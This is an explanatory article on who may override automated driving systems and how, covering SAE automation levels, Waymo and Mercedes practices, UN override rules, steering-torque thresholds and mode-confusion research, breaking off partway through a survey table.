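# Taking control from an automated driving system: who may override it, and how

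## The vehicles, the people in them and the ways they can intervene

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving, within stated conditions, without a person watching the road. Many cars with an ADS still have a steering wheel, a brake pedal and an accelerator pedal, but the effect of using them depends on the car. A driver can take control from a motorway automation feature by turning the wheel, while a robotaxi rider cannot take control this way.

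Drive Pilot is a motorway system of the first kind. Mercedes-Benz tells owners that steering, braking or accelerating can deactivate it, depending on the type and severity of the input, and that even an accidental movement of the wheel can do so. The robotaxi company Waymo asks riders not to touch the wheel or pedals and bars them from the driver's seat. If a rider grabs the wheel anyway, the car should come to a safe stop, according to InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’*, but only the trade press reports this. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), its passenger safety plan for California, Waymo promises a stop only when somebody has tampered with the sensors on the outside of the car. It is clearer that grabbing the wheel should not let a rider drive, because even police officers need authorisation from Waymo's staff before they can drive the car by hand, under the company's *Emergency Response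 Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025).

Both designs are reasonable because they make different assumptions about who is in the car. Drive Pilot needs someone in the driver's seat who can drive, while Waymo's service has to work for people who can't. In January 2026, Waymo was giving more than 450,000 paid rides a week. Regulators now have to write rules for both designs. In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

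### Who has to be able to drive

Engineers use "the driving task" in a narrower sense than people do in everyday speech. Its operational part is the constant small corrections of steering, braking and acceleration that hold a lane or a gap. Its tactical part includes deciding whether to overtake, when to start the manoeuvre and how fast to go. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an early edition of the engineering standard that most of the field's vocabulary comes from, excludes strategic decisions about whether, when and where to travel. A person who only picks the destination is therefore not driving, just as a taxi passenger who gives the driver an address is not.

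The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels that matter for intervention are 2, 3 and 4.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises throughout. This is usually called driver assistance, though SAE calls it partial driving automation and keeps "driver assistance" for Level 1. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the SAE standard, gives the rule of thumb that a person who has to pay attention is still driving. The person in a Level 2 car is therefore the driver, assisted by the system, and nobody seriously questions whether they may override it.

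At Level 3, conditional automation, the person may look away from the road. The system performs the whole driving task within its operating conditions, known as its operational design domain. It relies on a fallback user, who need not watch the road but must be ready to drive on request. Mercedes-Benz initially offered Drive Pilot only on 13,191 kilometres of German motorway, in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h. Outside such conditions somebody has to drive, so the system issues a takeover request. According to SAE's table of roles, as it appears in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 3 system disengages an appropriate time after that request, or immediately if the driver asks.

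At Level 4, nobody needs to be able to drive while the system is on. In the same table, a person inside the vehicle becomes a passenger, who does not have to drive or work out how to bring the car to safety. The system still operates only under certain conditions. Waymo lists all road types, speed limits and hours, as well as rain and fog, but excludes widespread snow or ice. Its cars drive themselves only within approved areas.

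When a trip can't safely continue, a system with no human to fall back on needs to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Some risk can remain. Waymo tells riders that the car will pull over or, if that is the safest course, stop in the road, where a stationary car is still a hazard. SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the guidance that accompanies the UN rules, would require a system that leaves its operating conditions to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it normally relies on a fallback user.

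The levels determine who *must* be able to drive, but not who else *may*. A privately owned Level 4 car could carry a licensed owner in the driver's seat, and under SAE's table that person may choose to take over driving after a request. Level 4 does not require designers to disconnect the steering wheel. One person can also change roles several times on one journey, for example, by driving to the motorway, sitting back as a fallback user for forty minutes, then driving again at the exit.

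### Who might step in

The supervising driver of a Level 2 car and the fallback user of a Level 3 car both sit behind the wheel, and both need to know how to drive. A passenger has no driving role during the trip, and the designer can assume very little about them. Waymo lets 14-year-olds ride without an adult in the Phoenix area, and it tests its app with screen readers so that blind people can use it. Some of its riders have been driving for thirty years, but the car treats all riders the same way.

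A trained operator supervises an automated vehicle or intervenes in its driving. Some operators ride in the vehicle. Waymo's trained drivers, for example, may take over at any time when they are in the driver's seat. The company trains them to do so for safety, to comply with traffic law or for what it calls "community values", and expects them to take over more often in atypical traffic.

Others work remotely, and the word "operator" covers very different jobs. A British working paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), sorts them into four groups. Remote termination disables an automated feature until somebody permits its use again. Remote fleet management means observing vehicles without driving them. In remote assistance, a person supplies information while the system continues to drive. The person performs the driving task only in remote driving. Most of what Waymo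 describes is assistance, in which its staff give the car information and suggestions about a confusing scene. In very limited circumstances, such as when a car has stopped in a freeway lane, Waymo's agents can also move the car remotely, at very low speed and over a very short distance.

Emergency responders are an unusual case because they arrive from outside and may need the car moved or kept still at once. They can immobilise a Waymo without anyone's permission by opening a door, since it will not drive itself while any door is open. If the doors are locked and they need to get in immediately, Waymo advises them to break a window. To drive the car away, they have to phone and get Waymo's permission.

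### Five acts that pass for "taking control"

People use the phrase for at least five acts, and in two of them the person never drives.

| Act | What the person does | Who drives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Turns the wheel or presses a pedal, and the input replaces the system's command | The person, in part or in whole |
| Answering a takeover request | Starts driving because the system has demanded it | The person |
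| Deactivation by a switch | Uses a separate control to end automated driving | The person, if the switch takes effect |
| Stop request | Commands the vehicle to stop | The system, until the car stands still |
| Change of destination | Enters a new place to go | The system |

A person who overrides the system starts the handover, whereas a person who answers a takeover request is responding to the system. Who started it bears on what should happen if the handover fails. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the new UN rules on this point, in papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Under their proposals, if the time for a transition runs out and the person is still not properly engaged, the system should bring the car to a minimal risk condition if it began the handover, but may go back to driving as before if the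 person began it. That seems right, because a system that requests a takeover may be about to leave its operating conditions, whereas one whose user simply wanted to drive can probably continue safely.

Pressing a switch often only requests a takeover. The same group wants the UN text clarified because a reader could take it to mean that the system must start handing over whenever the user asks. The group reads it to mean that the system should do so only when the user is available to drive. On Waymo's Jaguars, the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel don't disengage anything by themselves; according to Waymo, pressing one opens a call with its staff. By contrast, Volvo Cars' *Deactivating Pilot Assist* describes two ways to turn off an ordinary driver assistance feature, a steering-wheel button and the brake pedal. Either one ends the speed-keeping, distance-keeping and steering assistance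 together. Braking therefore both overrides and deactivates Volvo's system, whereas other systems may keep running after an override. Input thresholds determine how hard a person has to push.

With a stop request, the person decides that the ride should end soon, and the system works out where and how to stop. Waymo provides a "Pull over" button for this. When the rider presses it, the car announces that it is looking for a safe spot, and the rider can cancel. Changing the destination is even further from driving, because SAE classes it as a strategic function and excludes such functions from the driving task.

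A rider in the driver's seat, which Waymo's rules forbid but a private Level 4 car might allow, may press the brake pedal only because they want to get out, without wanting to drive. The rider means this as a stop request, but a system that honours the pedal will treat it as an override. If the override also deactivates the system, the car slows down in traffic with nobody steering. If the system adds the rider's braking to its own driving, the car may stop in the middle of a lane. If the system disregards the pedal (this is called suppression), the rider is alarmed to find that the brake doesn't work and probably presses harder. The best response for this rider would be to pull over at the next safe place, as if they had used the button.

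But the pedal sensor measures only force and travel, not why someone pressed. Another rider might press just as hard because a child has run out from between two parked cars, and for that rider "the next safe place" is far too late. The designer therefore has to choose an interpretation in advance, and the sensible choice depends on who is likely to be in the seat. For a supervising driver, treating the brake as an override is nearly always correct. For a passenger, either interpretation is a guess. In automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at low speed, EU rules leave this choice to the manufacturer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) includes a test in which a person inside the moving car uses its controls, and the driving task must then continue according to the strategy the manufacturer declared beforehand.

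### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Part of the trouble with "taking control" is that it runs together four things which researchers on human–machine systems keep apart.

*Ability* is having the means and skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. The means include time, so even a superb driver may lack the ability if there is only half a second to react. *Authority* is what a person or machine is allowed to do, and the designer usually sets it in advance. It can be authority to exercise control or authority to change who has control. *Control* is actually influencing events to go the way one prefers, through a working loop of perception, choice and action. *Responsibility* covers both the duty somebody assigns in advance and the blame or credit given afterwards.

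A driver who overrides the system or switches it off uses authority to change who has control. A rider who presses "Pull over" has authority over whether the trip continues, but not over who drives.

The researchers also propose that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The first limit is about fairness. The second is advice to designers, who would be unwise to give powers to someone who can't use them. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international federation of motoring organisations, makes much the same point about the new rules, that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is performing the driving task.

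Real designs break the ordering, sometimes on purpose. Engineers on HAVEit, an EU research project on highly automated cars, let the automation take over to resolve emergencies that develop faster than a human can react. The driver kept the authority to take back control at any moment, despite being unable to use it effectively for those few seconds. The designers knew this was inconsistent but accepted it because the law at the time required that a driver could always override the automation.

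The reverse mismatch occurs at the roadside. A police officer who wants to move a stopped Waymo out of a junction may drive for a living and can see where the car should go, but can't shift it out of Park until a Waymo employee has taken the call, checked the officer's identity where necessary and authorised manual mode.

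## What happens when someone touches the wheel, brake or accelerator

When someone pushes on the steering wheel of a car that is driving itself, the software has to estimate how much of the force came from the person, classify the push as deliberate or accidental, and then either stop steering or continue, all within a fraction of a second. It processes pedal inputs in much the same way, though they are easier to interpret.

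### Measuring the push

In most modern cars an electric motor helps the driver to steer, and an ADS can steer through the same motor. The steering column usually contains a torsion bar, a short rod that twists slightly under load. A sensor measures the twist, and software converts it into torque, which is the force multiplied by its distance from the centre of the wheel. For example, if somebody pushes along the rim of a wheel of radius 0.18 m with a force of 20 newtons (N), about the weight of two litres of water, the torque is 20 × 0.18 = 3.6 newton metres (N·m). The same push halfway along a spoke would produce half as much torque, and a push straight towards the hub none.

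The bar also twists when nobody is touching the wheel. If a pothole kicks the front tyres, or the motor turns the column quickly, the column has to drag the steering wheel round with it, and the steering wheel is heavy enough to resist. Software can correct for this with an estimate of roughly this form:

human torque ≈ sensor torque + (steering wheel's inertia × its angular acceleration) + friction

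Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the steering wheel has an inertia of 0.04 kg·m² and that a pothole accelerates it at 50 radians per second squared. The column must apply 0.04 × 50 = 2 N·m to turn the wheel, so the sensor reads −2 N·m. The reading is negative because the column is turning the wheel and not the other way round. Without the correction, this reading would look the same as one caused by a person turning the wheel. Adding back the 2 N·m gives zero (ignoring friction), which is right because no one is holding the wheel.

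The estimate is never exact. Friction changes with temperature and wear, and a thick steering-wheel cover adds inertia that the software doesn't allow for. A knee or a bag strap can also produce the same torque as a hand, so some cars add a touch-sensitive layer in the rim and a camera that faces the driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment to the UN steering rules lets official testers measure the override force with either the car's internal sensor or an outside device such as a steering robot. The robot seems the better check, because an error in the car's own sensor would otherwise go unnoticed.

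Sensors measure how far each pedal has moved and usually also the brake pressure. In some cars, automatic braking moves the brake pedal too, so the software has to compare the pedal's position with the one its own command would have produced. In other cases, a pedal moves only if something in the footwell moves it.

### How hard, and for how long

The software then needs a threshold. In another invented event, a person who is reading lets a knee rest against the wheel, applying 2 N·m for 2 seconds. In a further one, a person sees a deer and wrenches the wheel, applying 6 N·m for 0.2 seconds. The car should ignore the pressure from the knee but let the second person steer.

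| Rule for accepting an override | Resting knee | Emergency swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Torque above 1.5 N·m | Accepted (wrong) | Accepted |
| Any push longer than 0.5 s | Accepted (wrong) | Ignored (wrong) |
| Any push longer than 0.1 s | Accepted (wrong) | Accepted |
| Torque above 3 N·m | Ignored | Accepted |

Duration alone can't work here, because the knee stays on the wheel ten times as long as the swerve lasts. Any minimum duration short enough for the swerve to count as an override would also let the knee count. Multiplying torque by time doesn't help either, since the result is 4 for the knee and only 1.2 for the swerve.

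A torque limit of 3 N·m handles both events correctly, but it would ignore a driver who means to steer with less force. For example, a driver easing over to give a lorry more room might apply 2 N·m for 2 seconds, exactly as the knee did. No rule based only on torque and time can distinguish the two, so the system also needs information about the person.

One workable rule would accept any torque on the steering wheel above 5 N·m for a tenth of a second. It would accept a gentler push, above 1.5 N·m for half a second, only from someone who has a hand on the rim and is looking at the road. This handles all three people, but a sharp accidental knock would still pass the 5 N·m test, whoever causes it.

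### Letting go of the wheel

Once the driver's push counts as an override, the system has to stop steering, but stopping abruptly can be dangerous. If the motor is applying 3 N·m to hold the car in a bend while the driver pushes against it, cutting that torque at once makes the wheel jump, because the motor no longer resists the push. Engineers can avoid this by multiplying the system's command by a weight that falls from 1 to 0. In a hypothetical linear fade lasting 0.6 seconds, the 3 N·m would drop to 2 N·m after 0.2 seconds and 1 N·m after 0.4. A slower fade is smoother, but the driver spends longer fighting the motor, which is a problem when swerving to avoid an obstacle.

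Some carmakers do something similar in driver assistance systems. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) describe steering that resists strongly when the driver first turns the wheel and then gives way quickly as the driver keeps turning. They consider this especially helpful for a driver whose hands were off the wheel. Other systems resist so hard that owners complain of the car "fighting" them.

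### The rules for motorway systems

For a car with a fallback user, the main rules on overriding are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. Regulation 157 defines an override as a driver's input that takes priority over the system's control "while the system is still active", so an override doesn't necessarily end automated driving. Deactivation has its own conditions, most of which depend on whether the person is holding the wheel.

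| What the person does | Effect on the system | Does it deactivate the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Steers, beyond a threshold of force and duration | Must override its steering | Yes, if the person is holding the wheel and the system does not suppress the input |
| Brakes harder than the system is braking | Must override its speed control and start a takeover request | Yes, if the person is holding the wheel |
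| Presses the accelerator | May override its speed control; must start a takeover request | Yes, if it overrides and the person is holding the wheel |
| Uses the direction indicator | Must start a takeover request | No |
| Uses the off switch | Ends automated driving | Yes, with safeguards |

The takeover requests in the table also have thresholds, so that a foot brushing a pedal doesn't set one off.

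The steering threshold must include both force and duration, and it must vary with criteria that include whether the driver is attentive. A driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or making head movements directed mainly towards the driving task. UNECE gives no figures for the threshold and doesn't specify that it should be lower for an attentive driver, although that is surely the intention. The manufacturer chooses the values and has to justify them to the technical service, the body that tests the car for approval.

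The system also has to check that the fallback user is available, which is less demanding than being attentive. Users can show they are available by blinking or moving consciously, provided the system has detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds. Someone reading a novel can therefore be available without being attentive. The car may keep driving itself while they read, but a nudge from their knee should have to meet a different threshold from a nudge by someone watching the traffic.

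The test for the brake is simpler. The person must ask for more deceleration than the system is already producing, or use the brake to hold a stationary car still. The manufacturer may choose to let accelerator input override the system too, but the system must then still meet the regulation's requirements. This caution makes sense because pressing the accelerator by mistake removes the space the car needs to stop, although mistaken braking can also cause a rear-end collision.

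Requiring the person to hold the wheel avoids one danger of letting the brake pedal override the system, which is that the car could slow down in traffic with nobody steering. Suppose a fallback user looks up from a film at 100 km/h, sees brake lights and brakes hard without touching the wheel. The car slows as hard as they ask, but the system keeps steering because they have overridden only its speed control. It also immediately issues a request to take over. If they grip the wheel while still braking, the system deactivates and they are driving. If they release the brake and do nothing else, the system continues to drive, and no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began, it starts a manoeuvre to bring the car to a standstill. Braking in a panic can therefore end with the car stopped on the motorway, though the system will have steered it there. Under the changes that Canada and others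 proposed for the newer UN rules, the system could probably go back to driving instead.

Taking control requires less once the system has issued a takeover request or the car has begun its stopping manoeuvre. The person doesn't need to push. They only need to take hold of the wheel in response, and the system must confirm that they are attentive.

The off switch must also prevent accidental use, for example by requiring a long press, a double press or two inputs at once. The manufacturer must ensure that the person is controlling the steering when they use the switch, by putting it on the steering wheel or by checking that they are holding the wheel.

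After deactivation, the car may not automatically switch to a driver assistance mode that keeps steering or controlling speed, because a person who felt the car still steering could easily believe that the ADS was still driving. UNECE allows a corrective steering function that gradually reduces its support while the driver gets used to steering again. Automatic emergency braking and stability control must remain on.

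### When the system may refuse

Under the detailed rules of Regulation 157, the system may weaken or suppress a driver's input through the wheel, brake or accelerator if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. This is an exception to the statement in the regulation's introduction that the driver can override the system "at any time".

A collision is "imminent" here if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid it. Braking at 5 m/s², a car takes about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 130 metres from 130 km/h (speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). The system can therefore suppress the driver's input even when the danger is still a few seconds away.

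Suppressing a person's input is easiest to justify when a fallback user wakes from a daydream and steers into a lane where a motorcyclist is riding alongside. Refusing that input could save the motorcyclist's life. Suppression is harder to justify when the person steers towards the motorcyclist to avoid a ladder that has fallen off the van in front. If the car's sensors have detected the motorcyclist but missed the ladder, the system may suppress the swerve because it risks a collision, even though going straight on does too. Whether suppression helps depends on whether the system has detected everything the person has seen, and the person is most likely to intervene when it hasn't. UNECE permits suppression but doesn't require it, so manufacturers decide how far to trust their sensors.

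If the system is already braking or swerving to avoid a crash, a separate rule allows it to delay deactivation until the imminent risk has gone. In the HAVEit project, however, the driver kept the authority to take back control even then.

Another exception applies when the system or the car has a severe fault. The manufacturer may then use a different strategy for overriding and deactivating the system, provided that it declares the strategy in advance and the technical service assesses whether control can still pass safely to the driver.

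A data recorder in the car has to log each deactivation and its cause, including which control the person used, and each time the system weakens or suppresses an input. This should help investigators, but the minimum record consists only of the event, the reason, the date and time, and the software version. It doesn't include how hard the person pushed, and the time need only be accurate to within one second. Unless the manufacturer chose to record more, an investigator could learn that the system suppressed a swerve but not whether the person applied 2 N·m or 6 N·m to the wheel.

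Regulation 157 may gradually become less important. *UN R157*, a 2026 UNECE proposal, would exempt lane keeping systems from the regulation if they are approved under the new UN regulation for automated driving systems.

### The rules for driver assistance

In a Level 2 car the human is driving, so a regulator's main worry is that the system might be too hard to override. UN Regulation 79, the general regulation on steering, addresses this in its introduction, which the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/01* reproduces. It states that the driver can always choose to override the assistance by a deliberate action, for example to avoid an unforeseen object in the road. This does not depend on whether the car's sensors have also detected the object.

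In the 2016 draft UN rules for automatic steering, "suppress" applied to the system rather than the driver. Designers were to suppress excessive intervention by the system, such as too much steering torque, so that the driver could still steer. OICA's *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), from the international association of carmakers, asked for objective thresholds in place of the word "excessive".

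UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers newer Level 2 systems, has such a threshold and limits the force a driver needs to override the steering to 50 N. On the invented wheel with a radius of 0.18 m, that is 9 N·m, more than the 6 N·m of the emergency swerve. But a manufacturer can set the threshold far below this limit. Regulation 157, by contrast, requires manufacturers to set the threshold high enough to prevent accidental overrides and sets no maximum force. An over-stiff wheel is a greater worry than an over-sensitive one when the person is supposed to be driving, but the reverse is true when the person may not be paying attention to the traffic.

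Under Regulation 171, the assistance may stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority. If the driver accelerates, the system's speed control resumes afterwards, but if the driver brakes harder than the system, it must not resume until the driver takes a separate action. The system may also let the driver make small steering corrections, such as moving round a pothole. The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time, and no takeover request is necessary because the driver is still driving while the system assists.

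The two kinds of system are becoming more alike, however. A later amendment, UNECE's *UN R171* (2024), made it possible for assistance systems to start manoeuvres by themselves and skip some of their requests to put hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs reports that when a UN working party adopted a draft of further amendments in 2026, Norway's representative objected that such systems might come too close to automated driving. The objection also matters for overriding, because the 50 N limit does little to help a driver whose hands are off the wheel.

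### Sharing the wheel or switching off

Carmakers disagree about what a Level 2 system should do when the driver nudges the wheel. In Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, lane centring stays on while the driver moves the car within its lane. In GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot, as they worked in 2023 and early 2024, lane centring stopped when the driver steered. A Tesla driver then had to switch the system back on, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Super Cruise could resume by itself, but only after the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes after a lag. In all four systems, pressing the accelerator overrode the system temporarily, while pressing the brake switched it off.

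The argument for switching off is that it makes clear to the driver who is steering. Defenders of shared steering reply that a driver who keeps making small adjustments is already holding the wheel when something goes wrong. In experiments that Mueller and colleagues cite, people with their hands on the wheel responded sooner and made smaller corrections.

Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 American owners online between August 2023 and March 2024 to find out whether the design affects what drivers are willing to do. The owners were split almost evenly between Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan (including Infiniti), drove at least once a week and used their systems at least sometimes. To exclude people who didn't know the technology, the researchers asked them to identify symbols in a picture of a dashboard, for example the one showing that the car was helping to steer. Nearly 1,500 people failed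 this test.

The owners watched videos of a car of their own make with its assistance switched on. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup and trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line. In the last, the pickup swerved in and out of its lane, then settled on the line as the car went past. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer to one side of the lane and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

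| Situation | Owners of shared-steering systems, compared with the others: steering to one side | Keeping both hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely (95% confidence interval 3% to 77%) | No significant difference |
| Steady pickup | 26% more likely (8% to 45%) | 40% less likely (9% to 61%) |
| Swerving pickup | 29% more likely (12% to 46%) | 48% less likely (22% to 67%) |

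These are relative differences. The researchers first calculated odds ratios and then converted them, because odds ratios exaggerate the difference when an answer is common. Their formula is

relative likelihood = OR / [(1 − P₀) + (P₀ × OR)]

where OR is the odds ratio and P₀ is the share of Tesla and GM owners who gave the answer. For the swerving pickup P₀ was 33%, so an odds ratio of about 1.5 becomes a relative likelihood of 1.29, which is the 29% in the table.

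The "48% less likely" figure for hands makes a difference of roughly five people in a hundred look larger than it is. Faced with the swerving pickup, 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of GM owners said they would have no hands on the wheel, against 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners. More owners wanted to steer, with about 33% of Tesla and GM owners wanting to move over, compared with more than 40% of Ford and Nissan owners.

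People choose their cars, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers adjusted for how each person said they would drive without assistance or, for the questions about hands, for how often they normally drove hands-free. Comparing similar brands gives some further reassurance. Ford and GM both offer hands-free driving on certain roads, while the Nissan and Tesla systems in the study required hands on the wheel. Within each pair, fewer owners of the brand with shared steering said they would leave the wheel alone near the pickup. Still, the study recorded only what people said they would do after watching a video, not how they actually drove.

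Most owners of every brand thought their system stayed on while they steered, including the Tesla and GM owners, who were wrong. It is therefore puzzling that the design could influence how they drive. In the IIHS announcement, Mueller suggests that reactivating the system repeatedly is a nuisance, so owners may become less inclined to steer. They could form this habit without being able to describe how the system responds to steering. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it. The survey does weaken the case for switching the system off when the driver steers, because most owners of systems that do this apparently missed the clear signal it is supposed to send.

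IIHS rewards shared steering in its ratings. Its *automation safeguards test and rating protocol* recommends that lane centring encourage drivers to share the steering, because a system that switches off when they steer may discourage them from staying physically involved. This seems sensible for Level 2 cars, but it doesn't transfer easily to an ADS, because a fallback user is entitled to be uninvolved. If a Level 3 car went on steering alongside a person, it would also be less clear when that person became the driver. Regulation 157 avoids this problem by requiring the system to deactivate when somebody holding the wheel overrides its steering.

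### When the person is a robotaxi rider

Robotaxi companies can avoid the threshold problem by not letting riders take control. The software may still need to detect a push on the wheel, but it doesn't have to work out whether the rider wants to drive.

Waymo tells riders not to touch the gear shifter, the windscreen wipers or the centre console buttons, as well as the wheel and pedals. It says that it monitors important controls, but not what the car will do if a rider touches one. Its guide for emergency responders says that the gear shifter, the parking brake and the start-stop button don't respond to a person in the car while the ADS is on. Waymo suggests using this as a test, because if the gears change, the car is in manual mode. The guide doesn't explain what happens if someone turns the wheel or presses the brake.

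Would-be thieves have tried some of these controls. In March 2024 a man got into a Waymo in Los Angeles after it had dropped off a passenger, sat in the driver's seat and tried to put the car into Drive, but couldn't work the controls, according to LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024). A Waymo representative told him over the car's communication system to get out, and called the police when he didn't. Similarly, in January 2025 a man moved from the front passenger seat of a Waymo to the driver's seat and refused to leave. Police approached behind a riot shield and later released him at the scene, according to Los Angeles Times' *Man taken into custody after trying to drive off in a Waymo* (2025).

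What the public knows of Waymo's explanations of its response comes mainly from reports of these incidents. According to Police1, the company says unauthorised people can't operate its vehicles manually. When someone gets into the driver's seat, its support staff immediately receive an alert and can ask the person to leave, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). If the person refuses, Waymo's emergency response team works with the police, according to a company statement in Jalopnik's *Man Attempts To Hijack Self-Driving Taxi, Gets Ride From The LAPD Instead*.

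Both attempted thefts involved stationary cars. They show that a stranger can't easily drive a parked Waymo away, but they provide little evidence of what happens when a rider grabs the wheel at 60 km/h. InsideEVs gives the fullest account of that situation. Besides the safe stop, it describes manual controls that are disabled during automated driving, and support staff who receive an alert and may send an employee to finish the ride or help the riders out. InsideEVs names no source for these details. Motor1's *Man Climbs Into Waymo’s Driver’s Seat. Then He Gets A Call* offers some evidence that support staff get involved, as it describes a man who got a call after changing seats. Neither account makes clear whether pressing the brake would slow the car before it stopped.

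Waymo's trained drivers and authorised police officers use the wheel and pedals, so "disabled" can't mean that these are permanently disconnected. The company decides who may use them and when.

Getting that permission takes time. At the scene of a shooting in 2026, a police officer scanned the code on the side of a Waymo that was not responding to the people around it, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). He was able to get in about 30 seconds later, then took nearly another minute to disengage the system and drive the car into a nearby parking garage with help from Waymo's staff.

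## Mode confusion and accidental override

Mode confusion is a person's false belief about whether they or the system is doing a particular part of the driving. It can cause an accidental override, for example when someone who thinks they are already driving steers against a system that is still on. It can also result from one, when someone switches the system off by knocking a control and doesn't notice. An override threshold can distinguish a resting knee from a deliberate swerve, but it can't ensure that the person knows what the car is doing.

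### From the cockpit to the car

Researchers first studied "mode errors" on simple devices such as word processors. A user makes a mode error by doing what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this idea was too narrow for modern airliners, whose automation could change modes without a direct command from the pilot. They therefore wrote about mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Unlike a confused word processor user, a confused pilot can cause trouble without pressing anything, by failing to step in.

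One example of mode confusion is the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which was normally harmless. But because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had selected before, the input also started a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle, and the automation maintained airspeed by descending steeply. The crew discovered this only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

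*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists such indirect mode changes among the common design flaws behind mode confusion, along with systems that behave the same way in every mode except one or two. An accidental override in a car is much like the Bangalore case, because the person does something ordinary, such as shifting a foot, and changes the mode without meaning to.

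Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65% didn't realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they didn't switch it off. Only four of the 20 managed the automation without error, and one of those four said he was just following standard procedure. Some pilots could correctly describe the active modes afterwards but hadn't used that knowledge when they needed it. Most drivers get far less instruction than airline pilots.

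### What mode confusion is not

Suppose a car's automated steering has switched off on a motorway and the car is drifting towards the next lane. A driver has mode confusion if they are watching the road but wait for the car to correct itself because they think it is still steering. If they are watching a film, they are inattentive. Overtrust is a different mistake, in which the driver knows the system is on but expects it to cope with something it can't handle.

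Situation awareness is broader than mode awareness. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) uses the usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, which covers perceiving what is around you, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A driver who knows they are steering can still lose situation awareness by missing a motorcycle alongside.

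These problems need different remedies. A chime can correct a driver's false belief about the mode, but it won't correct an overestimate of what the system can do. *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding* (2025) tested 45 dashboard displays for Level 2 cars and found that varying the display made no difference to trust.

It is also hard to identify mode confusion from a driver's behaviour alone. A driver who takes both hands off the wheel in a Level 2 car may think the system is Level 3, or may know it isn't and not care. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* criticises researchers for often counting any behaviour that doesn't suit the mode as mode confusion.

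### Two opposite errors

The first error is believing that the system is driving when it is not. The person doesn't use the controls, so nobody is driving. They may even see the car drifting and leave it alone for another second.

The opposite error is to believe that you are driving when the system is. Novakazi et al. (2025) describe drivers who think a level of automation is off when it is active. These drivers make ordinary inputs, such as small steering corrections. If an input is below the override threshold, the wheel feels stiff and the driver probably pushes harder, perhaps too hard once the system stops resisting. If it is above the threshold, the driver's steering takes effect and the system may switch off, leaving the driver in control.

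Mistakenly believing that the automation is off is usually less dangerous than having nobody in control, except when it comes to speed. A driver who thinks that cruise control is off will lift their foot and expect the car to slow down, but it will hold its speed or even accelerate. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) summarises a 2003 driving simulator experiment by Furukawa and colleagues in which some participants predicted that the car wouldn't accelerate although adaptive cruise control was active.

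### When only the steering switches off

A person can make both errors at once if an override ends only part of the automation. Tesla's Autopilot, the best-documented case, combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls speed and following distance. According to the *Autosteer* instructions in an older Model 3 manual, even slight turning force on the wheel cancels Autosteer, with chimes, but leaves cruise control active.

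After such an override, the driver is steering and the car is controlling the speed. A driver who thinks both functions are still on will let the car leave its lane. A driver who thinks both are off may steer out from behind a slow lorry and be surprised when the cruise control, with the road ahead now clear, speeds the car up to its set speed.

The second misunderstanding seems to be common. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, surveyed 838 licensed drivers online, mostly in the United States and Britain. They asked who would mainly control the speed, distance and steering after a driver used the brake, the wheel or the accelerator.

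| Driver's input | Level 2: driver controls speed | Level 2: driver steers | Level 3: driver controls speed | Level 3: driver steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 87% | 77% | 83% | 52% |
| Steering wheel | 46% | 94% | 43% | 85% |
| Accelerator | 86% | 44% | 82% | 41% |

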